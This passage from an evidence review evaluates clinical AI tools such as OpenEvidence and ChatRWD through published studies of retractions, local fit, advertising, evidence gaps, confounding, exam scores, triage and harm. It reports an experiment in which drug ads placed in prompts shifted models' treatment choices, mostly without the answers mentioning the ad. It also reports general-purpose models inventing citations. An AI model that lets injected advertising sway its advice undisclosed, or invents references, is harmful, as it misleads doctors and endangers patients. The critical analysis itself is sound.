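Labenbacher and colleagues analysed OpenEvidence separately because it covers only medicine. It answered all five questions correctly for 2 of 13 articles. With so few articles, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 42%. OpenEvidence did well on the topic overviews, so its ordinary answers were probably safer than its score on the five questions suggests. But it was bad at identifying retractions when asked, so a doctor with doubts about an article should look it up in PubMed instead.

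Better retraction data can prevent much of the citing of retracted papers. In a test reposted by beSpacific, reporters asked four research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers. Consensus cited 18 of them, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without noting the retractions. Consensus then added retraction data from several sources, and in a later test it cited only 5.

Developers also have to choose between hiding a retracted article and labelling it. Tay found in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* that Scopus AI left out a famous retracted paper without saying so, while some other tools cited it and explained the retraction. Leaving it out is safer when a doctor only wants to look up a dose. But a doctor who remembers the study and still relies on it needs to know that the journal withdrew it. A retraction doesn't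 always overturn the finding. One of Labenbacher's 15 articles was a 2013 trial of the Mediterranean diet. Its authors retracted it over faults in the randomisation and published a corrected analysis with broadly the same conclusion.

### The same questions in six countries

The right answer can depend on where the patient lives, because diseases, available drugs and national guidelines differ. For *Promise or Precaution*, clinicians in the United States, Canada, Uruguay, Kenya, Taiwan and Oman tested OpenEvidence on ten standard cases in June and July 2025. They began each query with their hospital and country, and rated only answers within their own field, for a total of 80 evaluations.

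The raters judged about 88% of the answers completely or almost entirely accurate. They were less satisfied with how well the answers fitted local practice. US clinicians rated the management plans as better aligned with guidelines than the other clinicians did (P = 0.02), and found OpenEvidence more valuable overall. The cited articles came overwhelmingly from the United States, even when the query named another country, and none came from the Global South. OpenEvidence did not cite the Canadian Cardiovascular Society's guidelines for a heart attack case in Canada, and did not mention malaria for a feverish child in Kenya.

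The percentages are weak evidence. The raters, who were also the study's authors, knew which product they were rating. Three US clinicians supplied 21 ratings, and eight clinicians elsewhere, half of them in Taiwan, supplied the other 59. The statistical test treated ratings from the same person as independent. Each clinician rated answers for their own country, so differences between countries could also reflect how strict the raters were. The published statistics also contain errors. Several medians lie outside their interquartile ranges, which is impossible because that range covers the middle half of the ratings.

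The malaria omission is more convincing than the averages because anyone with medical training can see that it is a mistake. It also matters in the United States, where a doctor may see a child who has just returned from Kenya.

### Publisher licences and drug advertising

OpenEvidence's licences with publishers and its income from drug advertising could in principle affect which studies or drugs appear in an answer.

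A licence could unintentionally affect which journals the product cites. If the product can search the full text of licensed journals but only the abstracts of others, it will find more passages to cite in the licensed ones. AusDoc's *JAMA and NEJM back $1.5 billion AI 'that cannot hallucinate'* reported an expert's concern that basing answers purely on two journal groups could bias them. The product searches far more widely than that, so "purely" overstates the problem. Lotan and colleagues found reliance on a few journals in some specialties, but this doesn't prove that licences are responsible, because leading journals also publish many of the largest trials. Researchers could learn more by comparing how often the product cited a journal before and after its publisher signed an agreement, but nobody appears to have done this.

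Advertising has drawn sharper criticism. EBSCO's *Are physicians easy prey?* places it in a history of drug marketing that includes the campaign for the opioid OxyContin. EBSCO publishes DynaMed, so it has an interest in the argument.

OpenEvidence (2024) says on its advertising page that advertisers "cannot and will never be able to influence" its answers. It says answers and advertisements come from "fully unconnected systems" and that it clearly marks the advertisements. Its policy allows contextual advertising, which is matched to what a user is reading, and native advertising, which resembles the content around it. The company can change the policy at any time. No outsider appears to have audited the separation between answers and advertisements.

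An experiment at Mount Sinai, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026, suggests what could happen if that separation failed. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that the researchers gave 12 general-purpose models 33 clinical cases, with and without a clearly labelled drug advertisement before the case. The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the advertisement and 47.6% with it.

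According to *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), the effect of the advertisement depended heavily on the model. It increased how often the promoted drug was chosen by more than 20 percentage points in the three Gemini models and by 3 to 18 points in OpenAI's models, but had no clear effect on the three most advanced Claude models. In heart failure, two models went from never choosing dapagliflozin to always choosing it.

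The advertisements mostly moved the models from one acceptable treatment to another, and did not clearly make them choose unsuitable drugs more often. The models mentioned the advertisement in only 29.9% of the written answers that the researchers examined, so a doctor reading one of these answers would have had little reason to suspect any influence. A test that scored only whether the treatment was appropriate would not have detected it either.

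But the researchers put the advertisement directly into the prompt. If OpenEvidence's systems are as separate as the company says, its language models never receive the advertisements, and the experiment's results don't apply to its current answers.

Doctors see the advertisements regardless of what the models receive. *Drug company gifts, meals, and payments to doctors lead to worse prescribing* (Ferdinand, 2026) reports on a Cochrane review of 93 studies, which found that doctors who accept these benefits prescribe less appropriately and at higher cost. The review is only indirect evidence, because advertisements differ from gifts, meals and payments. Still, drug companies presumably buy the advertisements because they expect them to change prescribing, and the advertisements could do so even if every answer were unbiased.

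In May 2026 Nadler told Fierce Healthcare that OpenEvidence was developing a version without advertisements for large health systems. If hospitals adopt it, researchers could compare what doctors prescribe with and without the advertisements, and test whether the two versions give different answers to the same questions.

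## Questions the published literature does not answer

A product that summarises articles depends on somebody having studied the question. Suppose a doctor wants to know which of two blood thinners prevents more strokes in patients who are over 80, on dialysis and receiving treatment for lung cancer. If no researcher has compared the two drugs in such patients, a better search or a more careful language model won't help.

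Estimates of how often the published literature fails to answer a clinical question are rough. *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (Low, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) states that high-quality evidence supports less than 20% of daily decisions in some specialties, citing a 2010 paper in the journal *Congenital Heart Disease*. The chief executive of Atropos Health, which makes ChatRWD, puts the figure at 14% for medicine as a whole. Many of the other decisions may rest on small or flawed studies that a product can still find and summarise, so the share of questions with no study at all is probably much smaller than 80%.

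A product that finds no relevant study can say so, stretch studies of similar patients or treatments to fit, or run a new analysis.

### Admitting the gap or stretching nearby studies

It is hard for these products to report that no study answers a question, because they can't easily determine whether none exists or the search missed one. The search also seldom returns nothing, since embedding search returns the closest passages it has, however distant they are from the question.

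Applying findings from one group of patients to another is sometimes reasonable. Doctors do it all the time, and GRADE allows for it by lowering the certainty of indirect evidence. If nobody has studied patients on dialysis, an answer describing a trial in moderate kidney disease is useful when the language model mentions that gap and dangerous when it doesn't.

Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *CLADE*, tested whether nearby evidence makes language models less willing to admit a gap. They asked multiple-choice questions about drugs and diseases, with "Not enough information to tell" as one of the options, and gave the model a page of text about the drug. For example, lovastatin treats familial hyperlipidemia, an inherited form of high blood fats. Some pages named the exact disease. Others named only the broader category (hyperlipidemia), and the rest mentioned neither. These are the results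 for three small open models on the last two kinds of page:

| Model | Declined, page mentions neither | Declined, page names only the category | Answers correct, page mentions neither | Answers correct, page names only the category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.8% | 55.3% | 84.6% | 59.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 45.0% | 18.1% | 55.7% | 45.5% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 43.3% | 60.0% | 53.3% |

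All three models answered much more often when the page named the category, and about half of the extra answers were wrong. Part of the gap arose because those questions were harder to begin with. After adjusting for how each model answered without a page, the researchers estimated the effect at 13.8 percentage points.

The researchers also edited pages that named the exact disease. The models declined to answer 17.4 percentage points less often when the researchers replaced the name with the broader category than when they deleted the sentence containing it. This is good evidence that the category name itself caused the guessing. Telling the models to decline when a page named only a broad category did not solve the problem, and a model twice the size behaved in much the same way.

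Commercial products use stronger models than the experiment did, and a doctor's question has no list of options to guess from. The experiment also concerned the names of diseases, not the ages or other illnesses of trial patients. But a trial in "adults with kidney disease" is similarly related to a question about dialysis without matching it, and it would be surprising if such trials never had the same effect.

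### How ChatRWD runs a new study

ChatRWD grew out of "Green Button", a Stanford University project that used the records of past patients to answer doctors' questions. Atropos Health made it generally available in October 2024, after testers had asked over 2,000 questions. According to Fierce Healthcare's *HLTH24*, ChatRWD took an average of 5.23 minutes to turn a question into a finished study. This is far faster than the weeks or months an observational study normally takes, though still slow for a doctor with a patient in the room.

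One of Low and colleagues' questions was whether obese patients with atrial fibrillation have different stroke risks on apixaban and dabigatran, two blood thinners. ChatRWD would first use a language model to split the question into population (obese patients with atrial fibrillation), intervention (apixaban), control (dabigatran) and outcome (stroke). The model would also identify the type of study the question needs.

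The program then has to find these patients in the records, which are mostly diagnosis and procedure codes, prescriptions and laboratory results. It searches a library of patient definitions, known as phenotypes, for the closest match in meaning to each part of the question. Each definition lists the codes or results that qualify a patient. Stage 3a chronic kidney disease, for instance, is defined as a kidney function result between 45 and 59 on the usual scale. In 2025 the library held nearly 2,000 definitions, curated by physicians and other experts.

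The user can inspect and change the four parts and the definitions before the study runs. The program then follows fixed rules to turn them into code in Temporal Query Language, a language designed for searching patients' histories. The code selects the two groups of patients, and statistical software compares their outcomes. A language model then summarises the results in a report with the methods and charts.

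Statistical software does the calculations, so the language model does not have to produce a stroke rate from memory, but it can still misstate the result when it writes the summary. In 2025 Atropos Health published RWESummary, a test for choosing which model should write these summaries.

### Wrong definitions

ChatRWD can answer a different question from the one the doctor asked. In the study by Low and colleagues, ChatRWD counted antibiotics as migraine drugs and arm operations as leg surgery. It also sometimes treated "and" as "or" in questions about drug combinations.

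The last error could easily hide a real effect. Another of the study's questions was how survival differed between lung cancer patients who took osimertinib alone and those who also took an immunotherapy drug. If the program reads "osimertinib and immunotherapy" as "osimertinib or immunotherapy", the combination group will include everyone who took osimertinib alone. The two groups will overlap heavily, so the comparison may show little difference even if the immunotherapy drug works.

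Most of the physicians who graded ChatRWD's 47 answers agreed that the study design was wrong in 21 of them, including 9 with major errors. One physician wrote that ChatRWD often included incorrect diagnosis codes and typically missed time limits such as "in the last year".

A doctor can check a cited article by reading it, but checking one of these studies requires reading lists of codes that few clinicians know well. The finished report looks just as professional if the migraine group includes people taking antibiotics for a chest infection.

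Other researchers are working on the same steps. *CohortFlow* (2026) describes a system that keeps the analysis consistent when a user changes the definition of a patient group partway through. *ProCARE* (2026) describes a system that repairs faulty parts of its own code and includes a claim in the final report only if it has a "certificate" of the supporting evidence. Such checks should make results easier to trace, but a fully traceable study can still compare groups of patients who differed from the start.

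### Confounding in patient records

Suppose that two blood thinners work equally well, and that 20% of frail patients have a stroke within some period, compared with 5% of fitter patients. Doctors prefer drug A for fitter patients. If 20% of the patients on drug A are frail, its stroke rate will be 8%. If 60% of the patients on drug B are frail, its rate will be 14%. Drug A will appear to cut strokes by more than 40% compared with drug B, even though the two are equally effective. Adding millions of records will only make this false result look more certain.

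Researchers can correct for this if the records show who was frail. A common method is to estimate each patient's propensity score, the probability of getting drug A given the patient's recorded characteristics $x$:

$$e(x) = P(\text{drug A} \mid x)$$

Propensity score methods compare patients on drug A with patients on drug B who had similar scores. ChatRWD's reports use these methods, according to comments by two of the physicians in the study. But the methods can only balance the patient characteristics used to calculate the scores. A doctor may choose a drug because a patient is unsteady and forgetful, without entering any code for frailty.

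The outcome may also be missing from the records. Yang, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Investigation into EHR data coverage in the All of Us Research Program*, describe earlier concerns that records from the institutions recruiting for a large US research programme omit a significant part of participants' care. If a patient goes to a hospital outside the database for a stroke, the analysis may count them as stroke-free. This distorts the comparison if it happens more often with one drug than with the other.

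One way to estimate the remaining bias is to ask the system questions with known answers. *A systematic approach to improving the reliability and scale of evidence* (2018) does this when comparing depression treatments across four insurance databases. For example, if neither of two drugs can affect the risk of a broken fingernail, any difference in broken fingernails between the groups shows how far bias can move a result. The researchers use these control questions to adjust the uncertainty around their real findings. A product that runs thousands of studies could do this routinely, and the results would give a doctor more information than a general warning about confounding.

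Saurabh Gombar, chief medical officer of Atropos Health, told Fierce Healthcare that he ranks randomised trials run at several centres above results from the company's ChatRWD (*Atropos compares how well leading LLMs generate clinical evidence*).

### The 50-question test

*Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model, retrieval-augmented generation* (Low and colleagues, 2025) is the main test of ChatRWD against products that summarise articles. A preprint appeared in 2024, and the revised version came out in the journal *Digital Health* in June 2025. The study compared ChatRWD with OpenEvidence and three general-purpose models, ChatGPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three models are long out of date, and OpenEvidence has changed a great deal since.

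Atropos Health funded the study and employed many of its authors. Company staff chose the 50 questions, all sent in by doctors or similar to ones doctors had sent, and ran them through ChatRWD. Every question had to compare two active treatments and suit a cohort study, which follows groups of patients over time. The study excluded questions about doses, so the question about the 82-year-old's blood thinner would not have qualified. The questions also used only patient definitions already in ChatRWD's library.

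Nine physicians from outside the company, all co-authors, graded the answers after Gombar had trained them. They could tell which system had written each answer because the formats were so different, so this was not a blinded comparison. An answer counted as relevant, evidence-based or actionable if at least five of the nine said so. The best answer to each question was the one that received the most votes:

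| Share of the 50 questions | ChatGPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | OpenEvidence | ChatRWD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave an answer | 58% | 78% | 64% | 86% | 94% |
| Relevant and evidence-based | 10% | 10% | 2% | 24% | 58% |
| Actionable | 4% | 4% | 2% | 30% | 44% |
| Best answer (ties count for both) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 46% | 60% |

An answer was "actionable" if it was good enough to justify or change the physician's practice. One physician admitted rating ChatRWD's answers by whether they would make a physician *consider* a change, and doubted that a ChatRWD report alone would ever change an important treatment decision.

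OpenEvidence's score of 24% understates how well it performed. Most of the physicians judged 37 of its 43 answers to be evidence-based, and they rated none as irrelevant. It scored low because only 12 answers matched the question exactly. The other 31 were partly relevant, as one would expect from a product that extrapolates from related studies. One physician found that it often could not answer the specific question, while another thought its reasoning from existing studies was often sound.

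ChatRWD had an advantage on this measure because it designs a study around the question. The physicians could also count an observational analysis as evidence-based, just like an answer based on randomised trials. The 58% figure is not an accuracy rate, because nobody compared ChatRWD's results with a known correct answer.

In the published version, Low and colleagues add statistical tests. ChatRWD's lead over OpenEvidence was statistically significant for relevant and evidence-based answers (P = 0.007) but not for actionable ones (P = 0.21). OpenEvidence's 24% was significantly higher than Gemini's 2%, but not significantly higher than the 10% for ChatGPT and Claude.

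The researchers also checked whether the cited articles existed. They followed OpenEvidence's links, and searched PubMed for the articles that the general-purpose models cited:

| | ChatGPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | OpenEvidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations per answer | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 3.94 |
| Citations not found | 25.5% | 46.0% | 47.2% | 0% |

The general-purpose models wrote their references from memory, which is how most invented references arise. One physician said that Claude almost always invented the "perfect" study for the question. But another found that ChatGPT and Claude were very good at identifying older landmark trials, whereas OpenEvidence mostly cited reviews. ChatRWD was not part of the check because it cites no articles.

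The nine physicians in the preprint often disagreed. When they rated how relevant and evidence-based the answers were, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.79 across all five systems, but only 0.55 for OpenEvidence and 0.46 for ChatRWD. The overall figure is higher partly because good answers were easy to tell from invented ones. On whether answers were actionable, agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.38 overall and 0.24 within each of the two leading products. Another nine physicians could well have produced noticeably different percentages.

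### How the mix of questions changes the ranking

Three reviewers had searched the literature for each question and called it novel if they found no obvious match for its combination of disease, treatment, control and outcome. This gave 23 novel questions and 27 that researchers had already studied. The two products did well on different questions:

| Actionable answers | ChatRWD | OpenEvidence |
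|---|---|---|
| Novel questions (23) | 12 (52.2%) | 2 (8.7%) |
| Studied questions (27) | 10 (37.0%) | 13 (48.1%) |
| All questions (50) | 22 (44.0%) | 15 (30.0%) |

ChatRWD came out ahead overall because nearly half the questions were novel. The researchers had deliberately included extra novel questions, as they explain in the published version. If $p$ is the share of novel questions, the two products give the same share of actionable answers when

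$$0.522p + 0.370(1-p) = 0.087p + 0.481(1-p),$$

which gives $p \approx 0.20$. OpenEvidence leads if fewer than about a fifth of the questions are novel:

| Share of novel questions | ChatRWD | OpenEvidence |
|---|---|---|
| 46% (as in the study) | 44.0% | 30.0% |
| 30% | 41.6% | 36.3% |
| 20% | 40.1% | 40.3% |
| 10% | 38.6% | 44.2% |

The crossing point is uncertain because OpenEvidence led by only three answers on studied questions. A lead of one would put it at about 8%, and a lead of five at about 30%. There is no crossing point on the other main measure, because ChatRWD gave relevant and evidence-based answers to a larger share of both the novel questions (65.2% against 8.7%) and the studied ones (51.9% against 37.0%).

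Nobody seems to have measured the share of novel questions in ordinary practice, but it is probably well below half. In the preprint, Low and colleagues suggest that half may be a lower bound because so few decisions have high-quality evidence behind them, but they equate weak evidence with no evidence. Their questions also covered only comparisons between treatments, whereas many of the queries clinicians send to OpenEvidence are about drug information or diagnosis.

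A question can also be novel because nobody needs the answer. One of the 23 questions was whether the length of hospital stay after gallbladder surgery differs between patients on statins and patients on niacin. The answer seems unlikely to affect any decision. Others were much closer to real practice, such as whether the length of stay after spinal tumour surgery differs between two surgical approaches.

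Low and colleagues conclude that the products complement each other because at least one gave an actionable answer to 60% of the questions. This is reasonable, but almost all the benefit on novel questions came from ChatRWD, and only 5 of the 27 studied questions got an actionable answer from both products. A doctor with both would still have to decide which to believe when they disagreed. One physician noted that ChatRWD sometimes produced seemingly high-quality evidence that contradicted apparently good peer-reviewed research. In that case, the published trials usually deserve more trust, unless they excluded patients like the one in the question.

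### Answered with Evidence

Atropos Health has since developed its own way of scoring answers. In *Introducing Answered with Evidence*, Baldwin, Dinh and colleagues (2025), all from the company, had a language model decide whether the retrieved text directly answers the question, whether it is at least related to the question, and whether the answer sticks to the text. An answer gets a green badge if it passes all three tests, and a yellow one if it sticks to text that is related but doesn't directly answer the question. Everything else should get red.

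They applied the badges to three sources. Alexandria is the company's library of studies made from patient records. System and Perplexity searched published articles:

| Source | Questions | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexandria | 2,942 | 50.1% | 22.4% | 27.6% |
| System | 2,942 | 44.6% | 2.8% | 52.6% |
| Perplexity | 1,739 | 21.3% | 27.5% | 51.1% |

Alexandria, System or both earned a green badge for about 70% of the questions. Baldwin and colleagues conclude that published sources do not adequately address around 55% of biomedical questions, and that new studies based on patient records can fill much of the gap.

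A red badge does not show that the evidence is missing, because the badges evidently depend heavily on how well each product searches and writes. If they measured whether the literature contains an answer, two products that search the same literature should mostly get green for the same questions. System and Perplexity both got green for 11.1% of the questions they shared, compared with about 9.5% expected by chance. Their kappa for whether an answer deserved green works out at only about 0.07.

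The comparison also favoured Alexandria, because users had sent the test questions to Atropos Health, and Alexandria's library consists of studies that the company ran in response to such questions. No human checked the language model's judgements of the answers in this study. In one of the paper's examples, the model flagged figures in a Perplexity answer that were missing from the retrieved text, but the answer received a yellow badge when the rules call for red. Even a correct green badge shows only that an answer matches its source, so an answer that reports badly confounded results can receive one.

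In April 2026 Atropos Health reported another test of its own, on more than 5,000 questions from clinicians. It said its system gave evidence-based answers two to three times as often as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also reported that adding Alexandria to an ordinary retrieval system more than doubled the share of questions "answered with evidence". A language model scored the answers, this time with some human calibration.

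Atropos Health also says that it leads on green and yellow badges combined, with 88%. But it reports that GPT-5.4 got red for 8.70% of the questions, so GPT-5.4 must have got green or yellow for about 91%. The company dismisses GPT-5.4's yellow answers, 74% of the total, as fluent text without clinical grounding, but it counts its own yellow answers towards its "evidence coverage".

The meaning of the red badge had also changed. For the company's system, the 11.99% of results marked red were questions it declined to answer because it could not find enough evidence. Declining is often the right response, so it seems odd to give it the same colour as an ungrounded answer. But the company published no check of whether the system should have declined these questions.

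Alexandria now contains about 33 million findings, far more than people can review, and Atropos Health planned to reach two billion by the end of 2026. Only around 5,000 written summaries had gone through structured clinical and statistical review by the time the company described the method that spring. The number of findings also makes false positives a problem. If 33 million comparisons involved no real differences, about 1.65 million would still appear statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold.

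A language model reviews everything in the library and gives each item one of three ratings: pass, pass with notes, or pass with limitations. Users can also request a review by the company's own experts or by outside reviewers at Becaris Publishing, which publishes a journal on comparing treatments. The outside reviews began in October 2026, according to the press release *Becaris Publishing Leads First-of-its-Kind Independent Peer Review of Alexandria* (2026). Reviewers can catch a poor design or a wrong definition, but not a confounder that nobody recorded. A better test would be to count how often the library's findings agree with large randomised trials that have since answered the same questions.

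## Whether the answer is correct and safe

An answer is correct if every claim in it is true, and complete if it includes everything the doctor needs in order to act. It is harmless if following it will not hurt the patient. An answer can have one of these properties without the others. For example, an answer that gives the wrong year for a drug's approval is incorrect but harmless, and one that omits that patients can take the drug with food is incomplete but harmless.

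Suppose the 82-year-old with kidney disease takes ibuprofen every day for a painful knee, and the doctor mentions this when asking how to start apixaban. The product gives the right dose, recommends rechecking kidney function in a few months and explains what to do about a missed dose. Every sentence is true and every citation supports its claim. But the answer doesn't mention the ibuprofen, which makes serious bleeding more likely in someone on a blood thinner and can damage the kidneys further. If the doctor relies on this answer alone, the patient could end up in hospital.

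Checking this answer claim by claim would not reveal the missing warning, because that method covers only what the answer says. To detect the omission, researchers need a list of what a good answer should contain, which takes specialists a long time to write. Exams already come with an answer key, which is probably why exam scores are the easiest results to find.

### Exam scores

MedQA is a collection of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and most of them describe a patient. *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reported on 8 September 2026 that OpenEvidence's Darwin model was the first to score 100% on MedQA. Darwin answered all 660 questions correctly, according to Healthtech Analytics, while Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%.

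Claude therefore got two questions wrong, Gemini five and GPT six. A gap of two questions could easily be luck, so the test can no longer separate the best models. Darwin made no errors in 660 questions, which puts the upper limit on its error rate at about 0.45% by the rule of thumb used earlier for citations, but only for questions of the same kind.

Clinicians' questions differ from exam questions. A multiple-choice exam lists the right answer among the options, so a model can reach it by ruling out the others. Exam questions also include every fact needed to answer them, whereas a doctor may forget to mention the ibuprofen, and a good answer would then have to include a question about other medicines. Exams also don't penalise omissions, so the dangerous answer about the 82-year-old would have earned full marks on a MedQA question that asked for the apixaban dose.

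Memorisation may also have raised Darwin's score. MedQA's questions and answers have been public for years, and a model trained on them can recall an answer without working it out, which researchers call contamination. According to Kucharski in *Benchmark bickering*, OpenEvidence has itself made this argument against a *Nature Medicine* study that ranked general-purpose models above it. The argument applies equally to Darwin, and outsiders can't tell whether contamination raised its score without seeing what it was trained on.

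Darwin got a perfect score on one medical exam but did much less well on a harder one. It scored 72.8% on MedXpertQA, a set of specialist-level questions, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*. The three rival models scored lower.

Most doctors can't use Darwin, and OpenEvidence has published no comparable perfect score for Osler, its default model. The company had previously announced a perfect score on the licensing exam itself, two years after its models scored 90% (Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model*). It sensibly cautioned that the tests Darwin took measure how a model performs alone, whereas a clinical tool should be judged by whether it helps a physician make a better decision.

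Jagarapu and colleagues ran a pilot on complex subspecialty cases, where OpenEvidence scored far lower. Its quick mode got 34% right and its long-report mode, DeepConsult, got 41%. The company released DeepConsult in mid-2025 and likened it to a researcher with a doctorate, according to the library-journal review *OpenEvidence*. Both modes predate the September models. The seven-point gap is weak evidence that the longer search helps, because the study was a pilot. The low scores are more informative than the gap, because a MedQA score gives little idea of how a product will handle hard cases.

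### Eleven studies of OpenEvidence

*OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* is the only systematic review of OpenEvidence so far. It found eleven peer-reviewed studies in a search of four databases up to January 2026. Eight were mainly about OpenEvidence, and three used it as a comparator.

The review gives no pooled accuracy figure, and one would be hard to interpret. Some of the studies scored answers against guidelines, while others asked specialists for ratings or compared rankings of possible diagnoses. Overall, the review describes OpenEvidence as stronger on guideline-based questions than on complex cases.

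The product also tended to reinforce doctors' clinical decisions and seldom changed them. This is reassuring if the decisions were right, but an answer that supports a wrong plan is worse than no answer. None of the eleven studies followed patients to find out whether the product reinforced right decisions more often than wrong ones.

One of the eleven is the 50-question comparison with ChatRWD. Another, by Hurt and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic, used five primary care cases. OpenEvidence's *Mayo Clinic study*, an announcement on the company's website, reports that the product "performs comparably" to physicians' decision-making for common chronic conditions, and states that the company had no part in the research. That independence is a strength, but five cases can only show that the answers were generally sensible. If one answer in 50 contained a dangerous mistake, a study of five cases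 would have about a 10% chance of including such an answer.

Two reviewers independently judged the risk of bias in each of the eleven studies. They were satisfied with how every study defined a right answer, usually by guidelines or the judgement of several experts. But they rated the choice of questions "unclear" in nine studies, because the researchers had not explained how they picked the questions or cases. This matters for a product whose accuracy depends on the type of question, since a set drawn mostly from guidelines will overstate its accuracy. In five studies the reviewers also couldn't tell whether the published results covered every question asked.

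OpenEvidence changes continuously, so each study describes a version that may no longer exist. All eleven came out before the September 2026 models.

### Drug information

Clinicians often ask OpenEvidence about drugs, and dosing errors can quickly harm patients, but there are few tests of its drug information. Pharmacy Times' *AI and Drug Information* (2026) found two in a PubMed search.

In the first, Ipema and colleagues asked OpenEvidence, ChatGPT and three other medical chatbots 30 questions that drug information pharmacists had already answered. Three pharmacists marked each answer out of 25 for completeness, freedom from false information, supporting evidence, appropriateness and relevance. OpenEvidence scored highest among the chatbots, averaging 17.82, ahead of ChatGPT at 15.72. The drug information pharmacists' answers scored significantly higher than those of every chatbot.

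The total is the sum of the marks for five qualities, so a reader can't tell from it how dangerous the shortfall was. An answer could lose seven points for weak references and incomplete detail, or for a wrong dose. The separate marks for completeness and false information would be more useful to a hospital than the total.

Surbaugh and Moeller asked narrower questions about long-acting antipsychotic injections. They asked how to start each drug and what to do when a patient misses a dose, which often depends on how late the injection is. OpenEvidence was right 95% of the time and ChatGPT 40%, with Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity in between. Most errors were about missed doses.

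OpenEvidence scored 95% with one wrong answer, so the test must have had about 20 queries. With so few, its true accuracy on such questions could plausibly be as low as 75%. Its lead over ChatGPT is too large to be chance. These questions suit a search product because the answer is in the drug's label and the product only has to find it. But the product can still give a wrong answer when the label is correct, as OpenEvidence did when it recommended an overdose to the Wisconsin pharmacists.

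### Deciding how urgent a case is

Triage means deciding how soon a patient needs care. A mistake can keep someone with a heart attack at home or send someone with a cold to hospital. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of mistake in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*. They wrote each of 30 clinical scenarios twice, once with symptoms only and once with objective findings added. They then varied four details about the patient and the context, with two options for each. This gave 16 versions of each of the 60 descriptions, or 960 prompts.

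Half the prompts described clear cases and half borderline ones. OpenEvidence recommended a level of care in 449 of the 480 clear cases, and 71.3% of those recommendations were correct. The researchers compared the errors with earlier results for ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's product for the public, on the same test:

| | ChatGPT Health | OpenEvidence | OpenEvidence, symptoms only | OpenEvidence, with objective findings |
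|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies rated too low | 51.6% | 12.5% | 25% | 0% |
| Patients who could stay at home rated too high | 64.8% | 68.0% | 78.7% | 57.8% |

OpenEvidence missed far fewer emergencies than ChatGPT Health, and it missed none when the prompt included objective findings. Its most common mistake was sending people for care they didn't need. That is the safer mistake for a single patient, but a clinic that followed such advice would see roughly two in three of the patients who could have stayed at home, and sicker people would wait longer. Calling the results safe is also a stretch, because the product underrated a quarter of emergencies described by symptoms alone, and a nurse taking a phone call may have no other information.

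The prompts also included remarks meant to sway the answer. These had no detectable effect on OpenEvidence (odds ratio 1.08, confidence interval 0.62 to 1.88), but the interval is wide enough that a moderate effect in either direction is possible.

Kucharski describes the objection that the researchers who tested ChatGPT Health made it choose one option after a single message, so it could not ask a follow-up question. A nurse or doctor would ask for the patient's pulse and blood pressure. The same limitation applies to OpenEvidence, and the table suggests that it matters, since adding objective findings eliminated the missed emergencies. Sackett could do better simply because it may ask the clinician to clarify a question.

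### Harm in real consultations

The most thorough test of whether these products give safe advice is NOHARM, short for Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues built it from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. They introduced it in *First, do NOHARM* (2025) and published an extensively revised version in July 2026. Several of the researchers consult for Google or Meta, but none declares a tie to the companies whose clinical products they tested.

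The team chose 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and altered incidental details so that nobody could identify the patients. For each case, specialists then approved ten variations that should not change the advice, such as an added past illness, making 1,100 tasks in total. These cases are messier than exam questions because they keep some of the irrelevant detail and uncertainty of the original messages.

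The researchers listed actions a doctor might take in each case, 4,249 in all. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more meant that the doctor should take the action, and 3 or less meant that the doctor should not. A 9 meant that omitting the action could severely harm the patient, and a 1 meant that taking it could. The researchers counted a potential harm as severe only if all three physicians agreed that it was.

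This list makes it possible to score omissions. The answer about apixaban and ibuprofen might be marked as follows, with NOHARM's weights of 24 for severe harm, 8 for moderate and 1 for mild:

| Appropriate action | Harm if omitted | Weight | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribe apixaban at the right dose | Severe | 24 | Yes |
| Stop the ibuprofen | Severe | 24 | No |
| Recheck kidney function in a few months | Moderate | 8 | Yes |
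| Explain what to do about a missed dose | Mild | 1 | Yes |

Everything the answer recommends is appropriate, so its precision is 1. Its recall is the weight of the appropriate actions it includes, divided by the weight of all of them:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{24 + 8 + 1}{24 + 24 + 8 + 1} = \frac{33}{57} \approx 0.58$$

Combining precision and recall gives an F1 of about 0.73. Without weights, recall would have been 0.75, because the answer includes three of the four actions. The case would also count as having a severe error. The researchers picked these weights because similar ones ranked the systems in nearly the same order. The weights don't measure how much worse one harm is than another.

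A language model did the marking. On 1,410 items that physicians had also marked, its marks agreed with theirs about as closely as the physicians' marks agreed with one another (kappa 0.80 and 0.78, respectively).

#### What the test found

The main analysis covered 20 general or medical language models and four clinical products that use retrieval. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) lists the four products as OpenEvidence, Doximity Ask, Glass Health and AMBOSS's own LiSA. UpToDate Expert AI was not among them.

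Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error. More than 80% of these errors were omissions of something the patient badly needed. The systems rarely recommended something very dangerous.

Wu and colleagues also found that a doctor doing nothing would carry a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Every system did better, but the worst reduced this risk by only about a third.

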